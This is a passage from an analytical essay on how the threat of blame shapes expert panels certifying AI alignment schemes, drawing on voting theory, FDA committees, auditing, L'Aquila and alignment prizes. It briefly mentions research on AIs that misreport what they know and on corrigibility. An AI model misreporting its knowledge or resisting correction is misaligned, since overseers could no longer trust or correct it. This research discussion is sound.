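The paper's central result, Proposition 4, is that a large enough panel almost always rejects, however small K is. Under any fixed voting rule short of unanimity, the chance that one vote is pivotal shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but the chance of a false endorsement does not, as long as the panel keeps endorsing schemes that the shared evidence favours. If that evidence is wrong 30% of the time, 30% of those endorsements will be false, however large the panel is. The expected blame must therefore eventually outweigh the expected gain unless the panel almost stops endorsing.

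In a very large panel, one vote is unlikely to change the outcome, so W and C hardly affect how anyone votes, which leaves only the blame. Even members who care a great deal about the outcome end up in a similar position to experts who judge alone and care only about their reputations, who also stop recommending anything.

The result is different if the judges' errors are fully independent, as in Condorcet's theorem. Proposition 3 covers this case. If there is no shared layer of evidence and each judge has a separate 70% chance of being right about the scheme itself, a majority of 25 judges endorses a bad scheme less than 2% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about once in 77,000 cases.

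The risk of blame now falls as fast as the chance of being pivotal. A large panel of independent judges can endorse a bad scheme only if an unusually large number of them err at once, and the majority is then usually very thin. With these numbers, a judge who votes for a bad scheme that passes has a better than even chance of having cast a pivotal vote, so blame is multiplied by less than two, however large the panel gets. If the scheme has an even chance of working before anyone looks at it, and W and C are as before, judges on a large panel with an odd number of members keep voting honestly as long as K is below about 1.7, which is well above the 1/3 that ruins the 1,001-judge panel in the table.

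Midjord and colleagues stress that even the slightest chance of error in the shared evidence turns the second kind of panel into the first. This is mathematically correct but has little bearing on panels of realistic size. In the simplified example with K = 1/3, the endorsement rate falls below half at about 185 judges. If the shared evidence were wrong only 1% of the time, it would fall below half at about two million judges. In a small panel, the effect becomes serious only if the evidence is much weaker or the blame much heavier.

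### Stricter voting rules and shared blame

Requiring more yes votes can make a panel endorse more often. The panel of five with K = 2 endorses the scheme 30% of the time by simple majority. If it needs four votes instead of three, each judge is more willing to vote yes, and the panel endorses 46% of the time.

A stricter rule makes the panel less likely to endorse a bad scheme without the judge's help, so a yes vote carries less blame relative to its chance of being pivotal. In the full model, a stricter rule also lets a pivotal judge infer that more colleagues found the evidence favourable. Midjord and colleagues prove that judges never become less willing to vote yes as the rule tightens. But endorsement then needs more yes votes, so it can become either more or less likely. In their numerical illustration with 101 judges, tightening the rule raises the endorsement rate over some ranges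 and lowers it over others.

Large panels might also spread the blame more thinly, but Midjord and colleagues prove that this doesn't help if each judge's share shrinks too slowly. The share must shrink faster than one over the square root of the panel's size, because each judge's chance of casting the deciding vote falls at least that fast. If a panel grows from 25 judges to 2,500, each judge's blame has to fall to less than about a tenth of what it was. If blame shrinks only with the logarithm of the panel's size, a large panel still rejects almost everything.

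If a fixed amount of blame were divided equally among the judges, each judge's share would shrink fast enough as the panel grew to avoid this result. The Posicor coverage suggests that blame isn't always divided this way, since a newspaper can name every member who voted yes without criticizing each of them any less. In alignment, a few well-known judges would probably attract most of the attention, however many others voted with them.

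### Talking first, and voting unanimously

Most panels discuss a case before they vote. The 2013 draft and the 2014 version of Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek's *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* both find that, under any rule short of unanimity, a large panel still rejects almost everything even when its members tell each other all they know. The discussion makes the judges better informed, but each would still rather leave the yes votes to the others. The 2013 draft adds that judges may have a reason to lie in the discussion, overstating the evidence for a scheme so that their colleagues will vote for it.

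Unanimity removes this incentive to let the others take the risk. If the panel can endorse only when everyone votes yes, every yes vote in an endorsement is pivotal, so d = 1 for every judge. Both versions prove that under unanimity, after a full discussion, there is an equilibrium in which the panel decides exactly as a single judge with all the information would.

In the example with K = 2, if the five judges compared their readings and all voted yes whenever most were favourable, they would endorse the scheme 84% of the time, compared with 30% under majority rule. Each judge would be willing to vote this way as long as the favourable majority left them at least 67% confident that the scheme works.

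That 67% is the threshold of a single judge who faces blame, while the social threshold in this example is 57%. Unanimity removes only the caution added by the panel, so each judge is still as cautious as they would be alone. It also doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which everyone votes no.

The proof assumes that the judges want the same thing and will agree once they have the same information, which is often not true of alignment researchers. If a panel must be unanimous and its members disagree about the basic problem, it can endorse only what its most sceptical member accepts. The proposed prize for a solution that convinces both Yudkowsky and Christiano would in effect have a two-person panel of this kind. Neither could leave the endorsement to the other, but either could block it over a disagreement that years of discussion have not resolved.

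Jury scholars view unanimity less favorably, largely because of work by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), they argued that a jury that must be unanimous to convict can convict innocent people more often than one that needs fewer votes. In their model, jurors don't discuss the case, so each has to infer what the others saw.

Suppose twelve judges must all vote yes to endorse an alignment scheme, and one of them finds the evidence unfavourable. That judge's vote matters only if the other eleven all vote yes. Assume those eleven vote honestly, each judge reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time, and the evidence was equally likely beforehand to be favourable or unfavourable. Eleven yes votes then put the odds that it is favourable at about 4,800 to 1, even after counting the one unfavourable reading, so it makes sense for that judge to vote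 yes too. But if every judge reasons like this, some of the yes votes come from people who found the evidence unfavourable, and a unanimous verdict is much weaker than it looks.

Discussion solves this problem, because the judges no longer have to guess what their colleagues know. Peter Coughlan defended unanimous juries on these grounds in 2000, and Midjord and colleagues see their result as supporting his argument. A panel that adopts unanimity to counter blame should therefore have its members talk openly before they vote, or it risks more false endorsements.

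### When reputation favours endorsing

Bauke Visser and Otto Swank reached nearly the opposite conclusion about panel size in *On Committees of Experts* (2007). As Midjord and colleagues summarise the paper, committee members care about whether a project is good and about looking well informed. Outsiders see the committee's decision but never learn how good the project was.

The committee can then look competent by making an unconventional decision, since people assume that it would depart from the obvious choice only if its members had good information that pointed the same way. To maintain this impression, members hide their disagreements in public. In a larger committee, agreement on the unconventional choice is a weaker sign that the members' information matched. Members therefore have less reputation to gain from making that choice, and they make better decisions.

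Most people would expect a newly proposed alignment scheme to fail, so endorsing it would be the unconventional choice. By Visser and Swank's reasoning, judges might endorse too much if nobody would learn whether the scheme worked. This could apply to a prize for a theoretical solution that nobody can test for years. Midjord's model fits better when a developer will soon use the scheme and the result will be public.

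Blame can also fall on those who vote no. Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek's 2015 draft of *Over-Caution* leaves out the results on discussion and unanimity, and adds a penalty for judges who vote against a scheme that the panel endorses and that turns out to work. Their colleagues might think less of them, for instance. Call this penalty D, and let β be the probability that the shared evidence is wrong when it favours a scheme. A very large panel rejects everything if

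K / D > (1 − β) / β.

This happens when K is more than 7/3 times D if β is 0.3, or more than nine times D if β is 0.1. Only the ratio of K to D matters, because in a very large panel a judge only compares one penalty with the other.

When K is a little below this limit, a large panel can endorse every scheme the evidence favours and some it doesn't. When K is lower still, it can endorse everything. In both cases, rejecting everything remains an equilibrium. A large panel can follow the shared evidence faithfully only when K / D is exactly at the limit.

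The published version is Midjord, Rodríguez and Valasek (2017), *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs*. It includes both penalties, and its conclusion is more balanced than the drafts' title. If the judges' errors are independent, any combination of the two penalties leads to too many endorsements. If the judges share fallible evidence, the panel may endorse too much or too little, depending on which penalty is larger. The paper therefore supports the claim that blame makes large panels too cautious only if dissenters lose little when a scheme succeeds.

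That assumption seems plausible for a public inquiry into a failed scheme, because few people would criticise those who had voted against a scheme after it succeeded. It is less plausible in a small research field where judges work with the people whose schemes they assess. But D can only make a judge more willing to join an endorsement that the panel makes. If the panel rejects a good scheme, neither penalty applies. In later work, Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek find that rewarding judges for votes that match the truth is generally not enough to make a large panel use its information well. The size of the rewards has to depend on what the panel decided and whether it was right.

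### What the FDA's votes show

Midjord and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in 174 FDA committee meetings between January 2008 and August 2013. At each meeting, the committee voted on whether to approve a drug, medical device or blood product. The committees had 3 to 26 voters, with an average of 13, and on average 64% voted yes.

Larger committees voted yes somewhat less often. Each extra member was associated with a drop of 1.3 percentage points in the share of yes votes, or about 30 points between the smallest committee and the largest. This is a weak, simple correlation. Size explained only about 2% of the variation in the votes, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if size had no effect.

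The FDA's committees specialise in different fields, and some fields may produce worse products. If the committees in those fields are also larger, size will seem to matter even if it doesn't. When the researchers compared meetings of the same committee, the drop shrank to 0.9 points per member, and a drop that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

The FDA can also enlarge a committee for a difficult case. On average, 60% of the voters were temporary members whom it had invited for the meeting. If difficult cases led the FDA to invite more temporary members, meetings with a higher share of them should have had fewer yes votes. They had slightly more, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring, but the share of temporary members is only a rough sign of how difficult a case was.

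Even a solid correlation would not establish that blame was the cause. The data don't measure how much blame members expected or whether the rejected products deserved approval. The model itself allows the endorsement rate to rise with panel size over this range, as it does in the example up to 11 judges. These votes are compatible with the theory but give little reason to believe it on their own.

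### How well the model fits alignment judges

Alignment judges would mostly be reading the same experiments on the same few families of AI models. If those results are misleading about far more capable systems, they will mislead the whole panel. Adding more judges with the same training would do almost nothing to reduce this risk.

Researchers who start from different assumptions could help more, because they are less likely to make the same errors. Midjord's model barely accounts for such researchers. Its judges all misread the same evidence, which has one correct reading, whereas alignment researchers disagree even about what the evidence could show.

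Panel size fits less well. A prize would probably have between two and a dozen judges, far fewer than the number at which Proposition 4 becomes the main factor. For a panel this small, the size of K relative to W and C matters more than the theorem.

Suppose K is 10 and W is 1, and that colleagues vote yes 70% of the time, as in the example. If a failed prize-winner has C = 9, the social threshold is 0.9. A judge deciding alone would need 0.95, and a judge on a panel of five would need about 0.98. For a decision to lift a ban, with C = 999, the social threshold is 0.999, and a judge on the panel of five would need about 0.99903. Provided that judges give the harm its full weight, the same blame raises the threshold much more for the prize than for the ban, where it has almost no effect, so this kind of over-caution should be worst where a failure would do the least damage.

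A vote on whether there is "broad scientific consensus" could involve thousands of researchers, which is much closer to the panel size that Proposition 4 requires. Whether the result applied would depend on whether the votes were public and whether anyone would bother to blame one researcher among thousands.

Long deliberation should reduce misreadings, and it meets the condition for unanimity to work. But under majority rule, it also lets judges predict the result before they vote. A judge who knows that a scheme already has enough support can vote no, avoid any blame, and still get the endorsement. If several judges do this at once, the scheme isn't endorsed. Judges in the model all make this calculation, whereas some real judges would surely vote as they believed out of duty. Their votes would make it safer for the others to vote no.

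## Evidence from drug approval, auditing and other fields

Several professions certify things that can later do great harm, and some of their members have faced severe consequences for a wrong verdict. Their records offer a rough test of the two models. If blame for false endorsements drives verdicts, certifiers should become stricter when the penalty rises and more lenient when it falls. They should also be strictest where nobody can discover a wrong rejection. There is fairly good evidence that penalties affect verdicts. It is harder to establish whether certifiers are too strict when their wrong rejections stay hidden, because researchers cannot count errors that nobody discovers.

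### Blame and honour at the FDA

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined as a medical reviewer. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, while the company pressed her to approve the drug. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which it caused in about 10,000 children worldwide. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application, and in August 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey the government's highest award for civilian service.

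Kelsey's caution became famous because thalidomide had already been sold in other countries. In the single-judge model, m is the chance that someone tests a rejection, and in her case it turned out to be close to 1. If every regulator had refused thalidomide, Kelsey would be known, if at all, as an official who delayed a sleeping pill. Her case is therefore poor evidence of how much credit reviewers get for most rejections, though it may well have taught later reviewers that approving a harmful drug was the error to avoid.

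By contrast, newspapers blamed committee members for Posicor, which Roche withdrew in June 1998, a year after the FDA approved it. People remember these two cases because they are extreme, so the cases can't show how often a yes vote hurts a committee member or how much members think about blame when they vote.

### What votes reveal about thresholds

Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, tried to estimate the thresholds of FDA advisory committee members from their votes. They collected transcripts of meetings from 2007 to March 2020, covering 803 questions, 1,647 voting members and 10,390 individual votes. Members vote simultaneously and on the record, then explain their reasons, so anyone who later wants to blame a member can look up that member's vote and reasons.

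In the model, a member votes yes if the probability that the product is safe and effective exceeds a personal threshold. If correctly rejecting a bad product matters r times as much to the member as correctly approving a good one, the threshold is r / (1 + r). This has the same form as the judge's threshold, but r combines everything the member cares about, including patients' welfare and any fear of blame.

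To infer r from a vote, a researcher has to know how strong the evidence looked at the time. Canen and Iaryczower trained an algorithm on members' explanations to identify the words and phrases that go with yes and no votes. They then applied it to the company's and the FDA's presentations to the committee, and updated an estimate of the product's merits as the meeting went on. A committee that votes no after an encouraging presentation, for example, probably has a high threshold for voting yes.

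In a typical case, nine of the fifteen committees leaned towards approval and six leaned against it. The table compares six committees.

| Committee | Questions passed | Error it is more prone to, by the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Blood products | 96% | Rejecting good products |
| Vaccines and biological products | 93% | Rejecting good products |
| Endocrine and metabolic drugs | 71% | Approving bad products |
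| Antimicrobial drugs | 70% | Approving bad products |
| Cardiovascular and renal drugs | 55% | Rejecting good products |
| Cancer drugs | 49% | Approving bad products |

The share of questions a committee passes is almost no guide to how strict it is. The cancer committee passes fewer than half, yet its commonest estimated error is to approve products that should stay off the market. The blood and vaccine committees pass nearly everything and still lean towards rejection, presumably because most of what comes before them is good. (Those two estimates are shaky, since they rest on 24 and 15 questions.)

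Blame for false endorsements should push every committee towards rejection, but if it does, other concerns often outweigh it. The committee for endocrine and metabolic drugs fits this theory poorly. It had recommended Rezulin, a diabetes drug that the manufacturer withdrew in 2000 after it caused fatal liver failure, yet the committee ranks among the most lenient. Members serve terms of one to four years, so few of those who voted on Rezulin can still have been voting a decade later. Perhaps committees forget the blame once the members who suffered it have left.

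The votes also partly support Lukyanov and Vlasova's prediction that eminent experts are more cautious. Among members voting on the same question, those with more committee experience or better publication records were less likely to vote yes. The evidence on institutional prestige fits the prediction less well. Members from the ten top-ranked research institutions were only 1.6 percentage points less likely to vote yes than the comparison group, which could easily be due to chance, while members from institutions ranked 20th to 50th were 4.4 points less likely.

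A serious weakness of all these estimates is that Canen and Iaryczower did not check the committees' verdicts against how the products later affected patients. They counted a product as good if the presenters described it in language associated with yes votes. If the company, the FDA and the committee all misread the trials in the same way, the estimates will not detect the error, and such shared errors make large panels over-cautious in Midjord's model. The votes also cannot be used to separate fear of blame from concern for patients, because both raise r.

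### The same standard for unequal diseases

Researchers can also look for excess caution by calculating how strict the FDA ought to be. Regulators conventionally accept the result of a drug trial if an ineffective drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which cut-off would minimize expected harm. They used US data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

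An earlier working-paper version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* puts the best cut-off for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%, about eleven times the conventional 2.5%. It treats pancreatic cancer as a terminal illness with no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it finds even 2.5% too lenient.

To see roughly what these cut-offs imply, suppose half of the drugs in final trials work and the trials detect 90% of those. With a cut-off of 2.5%, about 97% of passing drugs work (0.9 / 0.925). With a cut-off of 27.9%, only about 76% do (0.9 / 1.179). Accepting that many useless drugs makes sense if the patients will otherwise die, because the harm from refusing a good drug, R, is then so large.

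Officials who fear blame and pay little attention to E and R would probably produce this pattern, being too strict about some diseases and too lax about others. But a statistical convention that everybody follows out of habit would have the same effect. The calculation also concerns the formal standard, which the FDA can relax for serious diseases, for example through accelerated approval. The calculation is better evidence that a uniform standard is a mistake than that blame produced the standard.

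### When the FDA overrules a no

The committees only advise the FDA, which fully follows 84% of their recommendations and partly follows another 10%, according to government figures that Canen and Iaryczower cite. When the FDA approves a drug that a committee voted against, patients take the drug and their results can test the committee's judgment, which doesn't happen with most rejections.

*More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* (2023) reports that Daval, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim examined the 482 new drugs the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. Advisory committees had reviewed 114 of them. In the median year, the FDA approved one drug despite a negative committee vote, and such drugs made up roughly one in ten of the 114. In six cases, the committee had objected on grounds of safety and efficacy. In three, it had seen too little evidence that a change in a surrogate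 measure, such as a laboratory reading, would benefit patients.

The most notorious case is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 after its advisory committee voted almost unanimously against it. Three members resigned in protest. The manufacturer, Biogen, discontinued the drug in 2024 after weak sales, before anyone had established whether it slowed the disease. So even when a product is sold against experts' advice, people may not find out whether the experts were right.

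The one-in-ten figure is the share of approved drugs that had lost a vote, so it isn't an estimate of m, the share of rejected drugs that people go on to use. Calculating m would require a full count of rejections, and the FDA doesn't announce when it turns down an application. Peter Lurie of the Center for Science in the Public Interest says the public doesn't even know an application existed unless the drug has gone to a committee or the company chooses to speak. This makes wrong rejections even harder to find than the theory assumes.

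Some rejected drugs are approved later on better data. The rejection may have been right on the evidence available at the time, even though the later approval can make it look like a mistake. A reviewer's rejection of an alignment scheme could likewise look mistaken if the proposer then fixed a flaw and the improved scheme worked.

The FDA can also avoid a reluctant committee by not consulting it. The share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee before approval fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The decline may have nothing to do with negative votes, since drugs with clear evidence don't usually need a committee. Still, if a panel of alignment judges kept saying no, its sponsor could stop sending it cases.

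### Auditors and the price of a missed warning

Auditing allows a more direct test, because the penalty for a false endorsement changed sharply in the United States while the basic task stayed much the same. US auditors check a company's accounts and must add a "going-concern" warning if they have substantial doubt that the company can survive another year. Choosing between a clean report and a warning resembles choosing between endorsing and rejecting an alignment solution.

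A going-concern warning isn't officially a forecast of bankruptcy, but Rickling, Bitter and West (2020) point out in *Going-Concern Decisions and the Global Financial Crisis* that investors and legislators often treat a clean report as an error if the client then goes bankrupt. They add that about half of the public companies that file for bankruptcy had a warning in their latest accounts. An unnecessary warning can embarrass the auditor if the company survives, a risk that judges don't face when they wrongly reject an alignment scheme.

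The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made class actions against auditors harder to win and, in many cases, limited damages to the auditor's own share of the fault. These changes lowered f in the single-judge model, which predicts that auditors would then give more clean reports.

Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, summarises research he did with K. Raghunandan on 383 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. After the law passed, auditors were less likely to have warned about companies whose finances had looked only mildly stressed. For severely stressed companies, the law made no clear difference. This pattern fits a shift in auditors' threshold for warning, which should change the verdict only in borderline cases.

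Because a study of bankrupt companies leaves out the survivors, Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*, looked at 1,871 companies under financial stress. After adjustment for the degree of stress, company size and debt default, going-concern warnings were less likely in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely still in 1999–2000.

Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, compared auditors of different sizes, using 694 bankruptcies from 1991 to 2001. The drop in warnings was especially large among the six biggest firms. These firms had the most money for a plaintiff to pursue, so they presumably gained most from a law that limited each defendant to its own share of the blame. This difference between firms is the best reason to think that liability caused the change and that the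 booming economy of the late 1990s wasn't the whole explanation. The evidence on smaller firms is less consistent. According to Rickling and colleagues, Francis and Krishnan found in 2002 that smaller firms had also become more lenient, though by less.

The penalty for failing to warn about a company then grew. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the following year. Nogler (2008), in *Going concern modifications, CPA firm size, and the Enron effect*, examined 1,204 public companies that filed for bankruptcy from 1997 to 2005. Auditors had given no warning that they might fail for 55.5% of these companies before Enron's collapse and 38.1% afterwards, although the standard for issuing a warning hadn't changed.

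Auditors' new caution after Enron didn't last. Feldmann and Read, in *Auditor Conservatism after Enron* (2010), studied 565 bankrupt companies and found that warnings rose sharply in 2002–03, then fell back to their earlier level. According to Rickling and colleagues' account of that study, the effect was still detectable in 2005 but gone by 2006. Rickling and colleagues found a similar pattern after the financial crisis. Among 305 companies that later went bankrupt, auditors warned more often during the crisis and for about two years after it, and then the largest audit firms became less cautious.

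Congress tightened the regulation of auditors in 2002, so some of the extra warnings after Enron could reflect better auditing, or fear of inspectors more than of lawsuits. None of these studies can establish which level of caution was right. A sample of bankrupt companies includes companies that auditors failed to warn about but no false alarms, so a rise in the warning rate could bring auditors closer to the social threshold or take them past it.

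For alignment judges, the fading of strictness matters as much as the initial jump. If they behave like auditors, panels will be strictest just after a certified scheme has failed and most lenient after several years without a failure, whether or not the schemes have improved.

### L'Aquila

Prosecution is a much harsher penalty than a bad headline. By March 2009, months of small tremors had frightened people in L'Aquila, in central Italy, and the government's Major Risks Commission met there on 31 March. Around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection department, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. Seismologists reject that claim. He also agreed with a suggestion that people should relax with a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people.

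In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that decision a year later. Prosecutors accused the experts of assessing the risk carelessly and giving false reassurance, although many people abroad thought the scientists were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake. The actual accusation is much closer to a false endorsement.

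The scientists had been more guarded than De Bernardinis. At the meeting they called a major earthquake unlikely but said nobody could rule one out. The public mostly heard the reassurance. A judge of alignment schemes could face the same problem if an official turned a qualified opinion into an announcement that a system was safe.

Some evidence suggests that the convictions changed behaviour. The commission's president, Luciano Maiani, and several colleagues resigned the day after the verdict. In January 2013, a few days after a moderate earthquake in the Garfagnana district of Tuscany, the authorities warned residents that another might follow. Thousands spent the night outdoors, and no major earthquake came. The verdict may have prompted this caution, but a single warning after a real earthquake can't establish that. By morning, everyone also knew that the alarm had been false. Experts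 who raise too many false alarms lose credibility, so they have more reason to avoid excess caution than a judge whose rejections nobody tests.

### Caution without public blame

Research funders have long worried that expert reviewers prefer safe projects. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran experiments in two real grant competitions at a US medical school, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, reviewers saw scores that the researchers had invented and attributed to other experts, and could then change their own. Applicants and fellow reviewers never learned who had reviewed what.

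Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, on scales that went up to eight or nine. The researchers concluded that negative opinions carry more weight than positive ones.

Part of this gap comes from the design, because a reviewer who had given a very high score could only see lower ones. Among proposals with middling original scores, where reviewers could be shown either lower or higher scores, they lowered their own by 0.63 points and raised them by 0.56. That difference is about the size of the statistical uncertainty in either number. When Lane and colleagues also adjusted for the exact original score, the figures were 0.66 and 0.50. Comparing several reviews by the same person gave 0.91 and 0.51, with wide margins of error. The asymmetry is probably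 real, but it could be quite small.

In the larger competition, the researchers also asked reviewers to explain their decisions. When reviewers had seen scores lower than their own, 85% of their comments dealt with the proposal's merits, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. Reviewers who saw lower scores went back to the proposal to look for weaknesses. Those who saw similar or higher scores more often just wrote that they were confident in their judgement or agreed with the others.

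Fear of public blame can't explain this, since nobody outside the administration knew who the reviewers were. Scientists learn to find faults in each other's work, and they may carry the habit into anonymous reviewing. Alignment judges would therefore probably still show some caution if they faced no blame. The experiment had no comparison group of named reviewers, so it can't show how much caution a public verdict would add.

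It also complicates the case for letting judges talk before they vote. If doubts spread more easily than confidence, a panel could end up more sceptical than its combined evidence justifies. But deliberation seems to help at the FDA. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that eight of the fifteen committees would be more than 10 percentage points less likely to reach a correct recommendation without it. FDA committee members hear answers to their questions, whereas Lane's reviewers saw only numbers. A sensible panel would have its judges discuss their reasons but keep their provisional verdicts private until the end.

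### Rating agencies and the pull of a fee

Credit rating agencies made the opposite mistake. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and their competitors grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and AAA is the top grade. Before 2008 they gave AAA ratings to tens of thousands of securities backed by US mortgages. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

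The banks that issued the securities chose the credit rating agency and paid for the rating. They could take their business elsewhere if they didn't like the grade, so refusing a good grade had an immediate, certain cost in lost fees. The career-concerns model in its simplest form would instead predict caution, because the agencies traded on their reputations and failures would be public.

The formula for a single judge can include such a fee. Let c be what the certifier earns by endorsing, whether or not the endorsement turns out to be right. Endorsing is then in the certifier's interest when

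p × s − (1 − p) × f + c ≥ 0,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (f − c) / (s + f).

With f = 99 and s = 1, the threshold is 0.99 without a fee and 0.49 with a fee of 50. If the fee reaches 99, the certifier will endorse anything. A bonus of 50 that the certifier receives only after a success would lower the threshold less, to 99/150, or 0.66.

Delay makes the problem worse, because analysts are paid from this year's fees, while the securities they rate may fail after they have changed jobs. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings in 2015, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017, roughly a decade after the ratings in question. The agencies had also all assumed that house prices would not fall steeply across the whole country at once. When that assumption proved wrong, no agency looked much worse than its rivals, and Standard & Poor's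 and Moody's are both still in business.

Payment by the client isn't enough on its own to explain the failure. Companies pay their auditors too, and auditors still warn about roughly half of the clients that go bankrupt. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without a disaster on this scale. The mortgage business combined those fees with a new product that had little history and a few large banks that brought in a great deal of work. (A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when factories stop choosing and paying their own inspectors.)

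### Where an alignment panel would fall

A drug company can't dismiss an FDA committee member who votes no, but a bank could take its business away from a rating agency. That difference probably matters more than how naturally cautious the individual experts are. Certifiers are likely to be too strict when the people harmed by a rejection have no power over them, a failure would soon be traceable to a named person, and nobody checks the rejections. They are likely to be too lax when a rejection would lose them a client and any failure would happen years later.

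An alignment panel could resemble either the FDA committee that approved Posicor or the rating agencies. It would be closer to the committee if a charity appointed its judges to award a prize for a scheme that laboratories will test within months. It would be closer to the agencies if AI companies hired its experts to certify methods for systems that don't exist yet. The same researcher could be too strict on the first kind of panel and too lax on the second.

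FDA committees regularly endorse things despite voting in public, so they don't fit either model's most extreme prediction, that experts stop certifying altogether. They passed about three-quarters of the questions in Canen and Iaryczower's sample, and about 71% if we leave out the FDA's own policy proposals, which nearly always pass. Some of these questions were only about safety or effectiveness, so a yes didn't always mean approval. The models predict no certification at all only if judges care about almost nothing except blame, or if panels are so large that a single vote hardly matters.

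The pass rate is also high because, by the time a drug reaches a committee, its maker has usually spent years testing it on patients and dropped the candidates that failed. The members can look at what the drug did to people like those who will take it. No comparable process has filtered alignment schemes, and nobody can test one safely on the systems where a failure would matter most. FDA committees show that a panel that faces blame can still approve something when its evidence is good, but they give much less reason to expect this of a panel whose evidence is weak.

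## What judges and reviewers of alignment work have done so far

People who judge alignment work have mostly answered easier questions than FDA committees, which vote on whether a finished product works. Several contests have paid for promising ideas, and since 2025 outside groups have given opinions on developers' claims that particular AI models pose little risk. None of these judges certified a full solution to alignment. These are prominent public cases, though, and some private or little-known panel may have gone further.

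### Prizes that reward progress

The AI Alignment Prize, which Paul Christiano funded, ran for four rounds in 2017 and 2018. Its organisers gave a few thousand dollars at a time to work they found useful. The top prize in the first round went to an essay classifying the ways that optimising for a measure can stop it from tracking what people care about. An essay like that can be useful without solving anything, so the judges risked very little by rewarding it.

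One critic of the contest asked what the prize had achieved by rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way before the contest. The funder answered that he wanted good alignment work to be well paid, and that if only work inspired by the prize could win, every entrant would have to pretend that the prize had inspired them. The exchange was about what the prize should pay for, so nobody needed to ask whether the paper's ideas would make an AI safe.

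In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, held a contest on eliciting latent knowledge. It offered up to $50,000 for a proposal and received 197. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 prizes of $1,000 each. The judges tested ideas by looking for a counterexample, meaning a conceivable way for an AI trained as proposed to misreport what it knows. When they announced the winners, they also published counterexamples to the main types of proposal, so they had in effect rejected schemes that they were awarding prizes to.

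A rejection based on a counterexample is unusually easy to check, because anybody can read the counterexample and attack it. A proposer who thinks the judges are wrong doesn't have to wait for someone to build the system. This has some of the same effect as raising m (the chance that a rejection gets tested). However, the standard is severe, because a scheme that fails in one imaginable case might still work in practice.

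The AI Alignment Awards of 2022–23 asked for essays on two problems. One was how to stop an AI from learning a goal that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in other situations. The other was *corrigibility*, or how to build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Entrants first submitted 500 words. Students would screen the entries if there were too many, and four alignment researchers would judge the best.

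A machine-learning researcher criticised the choice of those four judges after skimming their publication records and counting one first-author paper at a leading conference among them. The researcher expected them to judge well, but thought outsiders would see a field with hundreds of thousands of dollars to spend and no senior machine-learning researcher willing to take part. In reply, the organisers asked for suggestions of more judges.

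Another critic, who had written several papers on corrigibility, thought two of the judges believed that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment, and he wondered how they would treat a modest proposal. He considered the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved and cited papers with mathematical proofs. A reader of one of these papers thought it might well solve a simplified version of the problem, but that the hard part was getting a real training process to produce a corrigible agent. The critic volunteered to join the panel. If the contest had awarded a certificate, a panel that shared his view might have endorsed work that the actual judges would have dismissed, regardless of how much blame either panel expected.

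In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, held a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft (2023) named six winners out of 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, with prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. One winning essay, "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe", comes close to endorsing a way of training AI. But Schukraft warned that the judges "do not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries". They had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they disagreed with, and Schukraft could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing other winners.

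If imitation learning (training an AI to copy human behaviour) later causes a disaster, these judges can point to that warning. Paying for progress removes most of f, the loss from a visible failure, because it's hard to blame someone for having called an idea interesting. It also makes approval easier because contest judges compare entries with each other and normally pick a winner, whereas a certifying panel compares a scheme with a fixed standard and can reject everything. These contests therefore give almost no indication of how the same people would vote on a certificate. A huge prize for a full solution would remove both protections.

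### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewers of AI models have had to take firmer positions. The main example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models and has repeatedly reviewed the reports Anthropic writes on the risks of its own systems.

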